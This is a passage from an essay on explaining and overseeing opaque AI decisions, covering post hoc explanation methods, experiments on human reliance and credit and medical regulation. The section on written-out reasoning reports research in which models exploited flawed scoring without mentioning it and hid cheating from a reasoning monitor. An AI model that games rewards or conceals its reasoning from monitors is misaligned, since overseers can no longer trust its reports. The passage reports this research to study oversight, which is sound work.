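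Some of those substitutes work less well for machines. Doctors differ in their training and habits, so a second doctor has a fair chance of noticing the first one's mistake, but a second copy of the same model will make the same mistake, and hundreds of hospitals may be using copies. A doctor who rated an asthma patient as low-risk could explain that she was assuming the patient would go to intensive care. The pneumonia network could not have produced that explanation, because nothing in its inputs or its task distinguished a patient's illness from the care that would follow.

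In other respects, models are easier to examine than doctors. A researcher can give a model the same patient's record twice, once with asthma and once without, and repeat this for thousands of patients. A doctor would soon notice the pattern and might answer differently. Treating the two fairly therefore doesn't require the same evidence from both, as long as the evidence from each is good enough to find the errors that matter.

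### Reasons owed for correct decisions

The argument so far is about errors, so it gets weaker as systems make fewer of them. If a lender's system never made a mistake, no overseer could improve its decisions, but a rejected applicant might still feel entitled to know why the lender had refused her.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a moral right to explanation on these grounds. She bases it on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent and pursue their own interests when institutions make decisions about them. Someone who knows the rules can plan around them, and someone who knows how the rules were applied can challenge the result or argue that the rules are unfair. An applicant who learns that the lender counts part-time work against her could look for a full-time job, or campaign against the policy. She loses both options if she hears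 only that the decision was accurate. (Some laws also grant rights to an explanation, but the moral claim doesn't depend on them.)

The argument from respect requires giving applicants the real reasons for an output, whereas an overseer concerned with error can sometimes use reasons that had no part in producing it. Suppose a lender's system refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but the lender tells her it was because she missed a payment in March. She did miss the payment, and that might even justify the refusal, but the lender has still misled her about how it treats people like her, and she may waste effort trying to improve her payment record.

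The same problem arises in medicine. Véliz and colleagues imagine an opaque algorithm that recommends chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on a judgement about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, and neither the doctor nor the patient can find out what that judgement was. The treatment may offer the best chance of survival, but a patient who would accept a shorter life with less pain can't give informed consent unless she knows that survival was the goal. Improving the algorithm's accuracy would not solve this, because the recommendation may still serve a goal she doesn't share.

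The right can't plausibly cover every automated decision. Explanations cost money, and few people need to know why a filter put an advertisement in their spam folder. The claim is strongest when an institution has a lot of power over someone who can't easily go elsewhere, such as a benefits claimant or a defendant awaiting bail. Even then, a clear account of the policy and how it applied to the person may be enough, without details of the software. With a deep network, though, there may be no policy that anyone at the institution could state.

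The double-standard objection has less force here, because the duty to explain falls on the institution. A lender should be able to justify a refusal to the applicant, whether it relied on a loan officer or a neural network. If its officers routinely turned people away on hunches they couldn't explain, those applicants would have the same complaint.

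## Experiments on explanations and interpretable models

The case against opaque outputs assumes that people will catch more errors if they can check the grounds for an output. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia charts support this for doctors who examine a whole model before a hospital uses it, but most overseers deal with one output at a time. To help them, researchers have proposed post hoc explanations and interpretable models. A post hoc explanation is an account of an output that the model or a separate method produces afterwards. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. Both can fail because people don't use them to find errors, and a post hoc explanation can also fail because it misdescribes the model.

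### How post hoc explanations work

For example, the lender's scoring formula starts at 600 points and subtracts 2 for every percent of income spent on debts and 30 for every missed payment. The applicant who spent 35 percent of income on debts and had missed two payments scored 470, which was 30 points too few for a loan.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Here, cutting debts from 35 to 20 percent of income would have reversed it. A program can find such a change for any model by altering the inputs until the output flips, and anyone who can run the model can confirm the answer. But several different changes would usually work, and none of them shows whether the lender's rule is sensible.

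A feature attribution divides the output among the inputs by comparing the applicant with a reference case. Compared with someone who has debts of 20 percent and no missed payments, and who scores 560, this applicant loses 30 points for debts and 60 for missed payments. Compared with someone who has debts of 45 percent and one missed payment, and who scores 480, the applicant gains 20 points for debts and loses 30 for missed payments. Both attributions are correct, but a loan officer who saw only one could misjudge whether debts had hurt the applicant.

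In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so the order in which a program changes them matters. Suppose changing debts first lowers the score by 10 points, and then changing missed payments lowers it by another 80. In the opposite order, missed payments lower it by 50 and debts by 40. A popular method called SHAP approximates the average over all orders, which here is 25 points for debts and 65 for missed payments. Another method, LIME, runs the model on many altered copies of a case, such as a review with some words removed, and fits a simple formula to the results.

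### Whether saliency maps track the model

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image. On a CT scan, it would colour the areas that most affected the predicted probability of bleeding. The simplest kind uses the slope of the output for each pixel, which measures how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map that explains a model should change when the model does. They replaced the weights of a trained photograph-recognition network with random numbers, one layer after another, until no learned weights remained, and compared the saliency maps from before and after.

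| Method | How it makes the map | After randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output for each pixel | Map changed |
| GradCAM | Slopes for the network's last image-processing layer, which give a coarse map | Map changed |
| Gradient × input | Slope multiplied by the pixel's value | Outline of the object still visible, but positive and negative values scrambled |
| Integrated gradients | Slopes added up as the image emerges from a blank one | Same as gradient × input |
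| Guided backpropagation | Slopes, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Almost no change |

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels before training, so the network could only memorise them and did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if a map stayed the same after someone randomly assigned diagnoses to CT scans, it could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

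Such maps look convincing because they resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in an image without using any model. If a map outlines a bird, people easily assume that the network recognised the bird. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the failed methods had scored well on other measures of quality, so those measures had not exposed the problem.

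*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) complicates this result. It used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, so the researchers knew what a correct map should highlight. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. Whether a method passes therefore depends partly on the task. Nobody knows the correct map for most real images, so it is hard to say which test is fairer.

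Passing the test shows only that a saliency map depends on what the network learned. In an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight nearly the same parts of a photograph of a dog. A person who saw only the husky map would think that label was well founded.

Visual explanations can make people worse at understanding a model's errors. In an experiment in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), participants tried to work out which wrong label a model had given to an image. They were right 73 percent of the time without the explanations and 63 percent with them. The explanations lowered accuracy most when the model had confused similar objects or relied on the background, for example by labelling a bathroom with no curtain as "shower curtain".

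### Whether written-out reasoning reveals what changed an answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this text includes what affected the answer, researchers ask a question twice, the second time with a hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint must have affected its answer, and the reasoning should mention the hint.

In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions hints that change their answers. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When hints changed the answer, the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25 percent of the time, and that of DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. The researchers also trained a model in six settings where flawed scoring rewarded wrong answers. The model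 exploited the flaw in more than 99 percent of cases, but in five of the settings its reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2 percent of the time.

These models are now old, and a model can follow a simple hint without any reasoning. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested hints that took several steps to decode, and the reasoning almost always showed that the model had used them. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning detected misbehaviour much better than one with access to only its actions and answers, and that longer reasoning made detection easier. However, OpenAI had found earlier that year that a model penalised for suspicious reasoning could keep cheating without showing it in its reasoning.

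Written-out reasoning is therefore more useful for detecting a complicated plan than a simple bias. If an applicant's surname makes a language model more likely to refuse the application, the effect requires no intermediate steps, so the surname may never appear in the reasoning. An auditor who suspects this should change the surname and run the model again.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

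Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that better explanation methods would not solve the problem. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, because people could use the explanation as the model. An explanation that matches it in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and users can't tell which cases those are. Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She also proposed a weaker rule, under which companies that sell black boxes would report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

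Her proposal would rule out few systems if interpretable models were usually much less accurate. Rudin considers this trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth for tabular data, in which each column has a clear meaning, such as age, income or number of arrests. Many different models tend to fit such data about equally well, and at least one of them is probably simple. Her best-known example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County in Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used.

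The medical evidence partly supports her view. Caruana and colleagues' chart-based model did slightly better on the pneumonia data than a random forest. But logistic regression, which is also readable, had done much worse than neural networks on similar data in the 1990s, so a readable model may match a black box only if someone puts considerable effort into building it. The second Epic sepsis model also outperformed the simpler first one, although some of the gain may have come from adjusting it to local records.

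Rudin's claim is harder to defend for images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short formula based on pixels wouldn't help anyone. Her group built networks that classify birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples, such as a particular wing pattern. Their accuracy was within a few percentage points of that of ordinary networks. Critics replied that the networks sometimes matched patches that looked nothing alike to people. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes another image classifier designed to be interpretable, and its maps did change substantially when the researchers randomised its weights.

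No readable model can write or summarise text nearly as well as a large language model, so Rudin's rule is of little use to a hospital that wants to summarise notes. It applies better to a lender that feeds a table of twenty numbers into a language model to get a credit score, because a readable model might do that just as well.

### Readable models and overpriced apartments

A readable model might not help people catch its mistakes, even if it is as accurate as a black box. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Only some participants could see the model's formula, and in most of the experiments the formula used either two facts about the apartment or eight. The predictions for ordinary apartments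 were the same in every group, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the formula that used two facts were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black-box model that used eight facts. On average, participants would have done better to copy the model's prices than to adjust them.

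The researchers then included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate for this apartment was far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected the estimate less than those who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with prices closer to the American average.

This was probably because the formula drew attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a red warning about the unusual number of bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula again did worse without the warning, but with it the groups did not clearly differ.

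The participants were laypeople using one simple model, and experts might do better. The experiments also offer some evidence for readable models. The researchers knew which apartments the model would get wrong because they had read its formula, as Caruana and colleagues had read their charts. An auditor could do the same before a lender uses a model, and could then program a warning for the cases it handles badly.

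Showing users how a program works can also disappoint them. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, tested a program that rates the mood of writing. One version showed only the rating, while another also coloured each word by its effect on the rating. Users expected the coloured version to perform better, but changed their minds after using it. Their comments suggest that the colours distracted them and undermined their simple ideas about how the program worked.

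### Explanations that make people agree more

Many early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions, but in most of them the system was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made participants agree with it more often would have raised their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent of the time with the system's help, while the system alone was right 87 percent of the time.

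For a fairer test, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose examples on which the system was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the system 84 percent. People who saw the system's recommendation and its confidence reached 89 percent. Those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the system did not score significantly differently, at 88 percent.

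The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, the explanations raised accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by an expert did not significantly improve accuracy either, which suggests that poor explanations were not the main problem.

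Experiments from 2026, some with explanations written by language models, show much the same:

- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. By the override calculation, people like this would do better to accept everything from any system that is right more than about 60 percent of the time.
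- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when people saw the system's answer, and was 48.8 percent once they saw the explanation as well. The explanation did make them more confident. Researchers had told them that the system was right about 76 percent of the time.
- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on the system, and an exploratory analysis traced much of the increase to cases in which it was wrong.

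### Clinicians with faulty advice

Professionals have knowledge that online participants lack, so they might be better at recognising a bad explanation. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a study published in 2023. The Hospitalist reported that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants each reviewed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. They had to decide whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. About half of those who received AI advice also saw a heat map showing which areas of the chest X-ray the advice was based on.

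Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians were right about 73 percent of the time on their own. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The researchers also trained models to be biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Advice from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, even when the maps highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

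To use such a map, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, realise that bone density reflects age, and conclude that the model is probably relying on the patient's age. A note that the model rates nearly everyone over 80 as likely to have pneumonia would have been much easier to use, but somebody would have had to discover the pattern first.

Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, so readers had good reason to trust the rest. The experiment provides stronger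 evidence of automation bias among experts at their own work than the earlier survey of 13 studies found.

The most encouraging recent result also comes from a study of radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 real cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others had help from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, which provided a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief answer.

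Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors, but their data only partly support this. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it answered briefly. The advantage of the reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference. It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which the advice was equally good in every group, though these were also the cases in which help was likely to matter least. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, the reasoning didn't make radiologists reject the diagnosis more often. They adopted it 30.4 percent of the time after reading the step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent after the brief answer. Those who saw the list of five diagnoses adopted a wrong first diagnosis 80 percent of the time.

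In medical imaging, clinicians' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its usefulness. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heat maps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was unclear. In several studies, explanations that used similar past cases or familiar medical concepts were associated with both better opinions and better decisions. The reviewers consider the evidence fragile and rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

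### The average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread in the results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23).

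Neither adding an explanation nor showing the system's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Their joint performance depended on which was better at the task alone. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for three tasks, two of which show the contrast clearly. In classifying bird photographs, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the corresponding scores were 55, 73 and 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

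They suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations. That may go too far, because their average combines very different explanations and the results varied greatly between experiments. An explanation that helps in one setting and misleads in another would also show no effect on average. The experiments also predate most research on explanations written by language models.

### Conditions under which explanations help

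Some positive results come from experiments that could not have detected overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations improved accuracy, but participants received only correct advice. Explanations that persuaded people to accept any advice, right or wrong, would also have improved accuracy in this experiment.

Among experiments that include wrong advice, the most important difference seems to be whether the explanation lets people verify the answer. The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued this in 2023, and an experiment by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues from the same year illustrates it. An AI system suggested the way out of a maze. In difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions if they also saw an explanation of the route. They could follow the route until it hit a wall,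 which was much easier than solving the maze themselves.

This helps explain several of the other results. In Bansal and colleagues' study, highlights improved people's accuracy on book reviews when the recommendation was wrong, and most people could see the right answer to those for themselves. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations improved performance among 4,302 laypeople who classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal with the evidence in front of them. Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps showed which parts of the image influenced the model but did not help a clinician establish whether the patient had pneumonia.

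Verification also takes effort, and people may skip it if the explanation sounds good enough. The apartment experiments suggest that asking people for their own judgement first and warning them about unusual cases may help, and both are easy to do. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes methods like these, which encourage people to consider the evidence themselves, from explanations meant to help them understand the system.

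A loan officer can verify only part of a model's prediction from an applicant's file. The file shows whether the applicant missed two payments, but the lender has to follow many loans over time to find out whether such applicants default as often as the model predicts.

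## Opaque decisions in credit, medicine and public administration

Experiments can show which explanations help people catch errors, but the law largely determines which explanations a loan officer, a doctor or a rejected applicant receives. The rules are oldest in credit, where American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusals since the 1970s, long before any used deep learning. The rules for medicine and public administration are newer and patchier. The EU's AI Act will cover parts of all three fields, but the EU has postponed the relevant duties.

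### American refusal notices

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application, closes an account or declines to raise a credit limit must give the customer its principal reasons or explain how to request them. The lender has 30 days from the time an application is complete. Telling applicants that they didn't reach the qualifying score is not enough.

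The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency responsible for the regulation. Its official interpretation is the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, which has these rules on reasons:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The age of the applicant's car is one example.
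- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.
- No fixed number of reasons is required, but more than four are unlikely to help.

An applicant can therefore learn which facts to look into, but not how much each one mattered or what would have changed the result. The notice covers only the output, and the lender doesn't have to disclose anything about the data behind its model.

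Even an honest lender has some choice about which reasons to list. The CFPB accepts at least two methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The applicant in the earlier example spent 35 percent of her income on debts, had two missed payments on file and scored 470, 30 points short of a loan. The averages below are invented.

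| | Points lost for debts | Points lost for missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 70 | 60 |
| Average applicant who just passed | 40 | 60 |
| Average of all applicants | 60 | 15 |

By the first method, her debts are the only reason, because she lost no more points for missed payments than applicants who barely passed. By the second, missed payments are the main reason and debts a much smaller one. The choice of method matters because one of the missed payments was somebody else's, and without it she would have got the loan. A notice that listed only debts would give her no reason to look for the mistake. She might still find it through another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires a lender to say when it relied on an outside credit report. She could then get a free copy of the report and dispute the entry.

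### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

Lenders that use neural networks may not know the reasons for their own credit decisions. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders could not use an algorithm if its complexity prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model was no defence. A footnote added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders had to be able to confirm that the approximation was accurate, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

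A second circular, the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), stated that lenders could not rely on the checklist in the agency's sample notices if its entries, such as "Insufficient number of credit references provided", did not accurately describe why they had refused someone. This is likely to be a problem for a model that uses hundreds of unusual inputs.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. It said that it was cutting back its enforcement and now issued guidance only where that guidance was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It added that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center counts 67 withdrawn documents and notes in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the notice doesn't question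 the content or conclusions of any of them.

The statute and Regulation B remain in force, and neither makes an exception for complex models. But lenders and applicants no longer have the explicit warning about post hoc explanations. A lender that takes its reasons from a method such as SHAP may now find it easier to argue that a rough approximation is good enough, although the official interpretation still requires the reasons to match the factors actually scored.

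The CFPB changed Regulation B in April 2026. The law firm Cooley reports in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that the new rule took effect on 21 July and eliminates the test for disparate impact, which occurs when a policy that looks neutral harms one group more than others. The duty to give reasons is not among the rule's main changes, but a refusal notice covers only one person, so it cannot show a pattern across thousands of applicants. Finding such patterns now depends more on the states. Steptoe, another law firm, cites a settlement between Massachusetts and a student lender, partly over AI models that could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

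### Who has to explain a credit score in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any organisation that decides how to use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In most of these cases, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

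For years it was unclear who owed this information when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. In one case, SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA disclosed it and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

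The EU's top court, the CJEU (2023), held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap in legal protection. The agency would not have to explain the loan decision because it hadn't made it, and the lender could not explain the score because the agency had calculated it.

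The ruling did not settle what an explanation must contain. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check, told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each of her factors, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check Dun & Bradstreet's explanation.

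The CJEU took a different view of what would help her, ruling that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

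The court also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer can see. This could help with the expert's worry that a customer can't easily tell whether a simple explanation is true, because a court that has seen the formula can recalculate her score.

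### One applicant under both systems

Suppose the applicant with 470 points lives in Austria and the lender's computer refuses her automatically. She can ask for an explanation and for the personal data the lender used, which would show both missed payments. The lender might tell her that with one missed payment instead of two she would have scored 500 and got the loan, which would give her good reason to check both payments. It might equally tell her that she could have got the loan by cutting her debts to 20 percent of income, and then she would have to notice the mistake in the data herself.

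| | American notice | GDPR explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When she is entitled to it | After any refusal, including one by a loan officer | If the decision was fully automated or rested heavily on an automated score |
| Who provides it | The lender | The lender, or the agency whose score was decisive |
| What she learns | The principal factors | How the system used her data, perhaps with a change that would have altered the result |
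| What she can do next | Correct her credit report and apply again | Correct her data, have a person intervene and contest the decision |
| What she learns about the training data | Nothing | Nothing, unless her own records were in it |

The European explanation gives borrowers more information than the American notice, but lenders can avoid it more easily. If an Austrian loan officer had seriously considered her file before refusing her, Article 22 would probably not have applied. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive narrows this gap by giving borrowers, from 20 November 2026, a right to an explanation whenever a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness, even if a person takes the final decision.

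SCHUFA has since replaced its score with a simpler one. According to BIIA, a trade association, the new score uses twelve of 250 possible criteria and ranges from 100 to 999 points. SCHUFA says that people can calculate it themselves without knowing statistics, and that lenders see the same number. Even with this more interpretable score, the German consumer federation vzbv (2026) reports complaints from people whose ratings fell from excellent to "good" or worse although their finances had not changed. One of them called the drop neither transparent nor justified.

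People who complain to a consumer group are not a representative sample, since those whose scores rose had no reason to write. But the complaints show that people can recalculate a score without knowing whether each criterion deserves its points.

The right in Article 22 of the GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, interpreted them as meaning that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft from the member states later dropped that change, as EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus*. The GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

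### What medical regulators ask for

Patients have no equivalent of a refusal notice. The rules in medicine mostly concern what manufacturers tell hospitals and doctors. In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published joint transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. They recommend that manufacturers describe a device's purpose, performance, development, known biases and data gaps. They also recommend explaining its logic "when available", which implies that some devices have no such explanation.

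These principles cover both data and outputs, but they aren't binding, and manufacturers have disclosed little. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices and found that 3.6 percent reported the race or ethnicity of the patients studied. About four in five did not give the patients' ages, so a reader could not tell from them whether the device had been tested on children. A 2025 study, *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices*, gave about 1,000 devices an average transparency score of 3.3 out of 17 and found that around nine in ten summaries did not identify the source of the training data.

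Disclosure is not much better in Europe. Fehr and colleagues (2024) assessed 14 radiology products approved for sale there and, for the typical product, found less than a third of the information they looked for. All three studies relied on public documents, and regulators may have seen more. Fuller disclosure to regulators would help keep bad devices off the market, but it would not help a hospital choose between two approved ones. Many of the devices also predate the 2024 principles.

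American law gives some software developers a reason to make outputs checkable. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the doctor must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software. A program that lists the guideline and test results behind its advice might qualify. The CT tool could not, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. Its manufacturer must satisfy the FDA that the tool is safe and effective, which is possible even if its output is opaque. The law thus treats checkable grounds and evidence of performance as two routes to the market, which gives those who defend tested performance much of what they want.

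The strongest rule on data visibility applies to the companies that supply electronic patient records. Since January 2025, those that want federal certification have had to give hospitals information on 31 "source attributes" of any predictive tool they supply as part of their product. The attributes include:

- which patients the training data included and excluded
- how representative they were, and how relevant the data are to the place where the hospital will use the tool
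- whether the tool uses facts such as race or age
- how well it performed, including in any external tests
- how often the developer updates and rechecks it

A hospital considering Epic's sepsis model could use these attributes to decide what to test before switching it on. They describe the tool as a whole, so a nurse would not learn from them why one patient's score was high. The rule also doesn't set a minimum standard, and a supplier can comply by stating that it did no external test.

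In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing this requirement as part of a wide cut in its certification rules. Hospitals that want to keep receiving the information would be wise to require it in their contracts.

### Two courts on secret risk scores

In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending, which rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not challenge the scores' scientific validity.

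The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It noted that the scores came from public records and Loomis's questionnaire answers, which he could check for mistakes, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court required future reports to warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders and not individuals, that some studies had questioned whether they overrate the risk posed by minority offenders, and that nobody had validated them for Wisconsin. It did not order the company to reveal anything. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

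Loomis could correct a false entry, as the court said, but he couldn't find out whether the program gave too much weight to a true one. The warnings give a judge reason to doubt every score but no way to tell which scores are wrong. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem in the case.

A Dutch court reached the opposite result in a 2020 case about System Risk Indication, or SyRI. The system linked records from several government bodies, including those on work, taxes, housing and benefits, and flagged people who might be committing fraud. Agencies used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The government refused to publish the risk model or its indicators because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. No one was required to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

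The District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but they found the system too opaque for anyone to verify. The court itself could not establish exactly how it worked or rule out discrimination against poorer people and immigrants. People could not trace how the state had used their data or defend themselves against the result. The government did not appeal.

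Much of the difference comes from who had the burden of proof, because secrecy hurt the side that had it. Loomis had to show that the sentencing had been unfair, whereas in the Dutch case the state had to justify its intrusion into people's lives. The government could have guarded against gaming and still shown the indicators to an independent auditor.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems reach both the data and the outputs. High-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits and predicting reoffending, as well as many medical devices. (The training data summary under Article 53(1)(d) is a separate duty for general-purpose models.)

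| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data governance | Developer | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. Examine where they came from, how people labelled them, what they are assumed to measure, and what biases and gaps they have. |
| 13, information for deployers | Developer | Provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, include its performance for particular groups and relevant information about the training data. |
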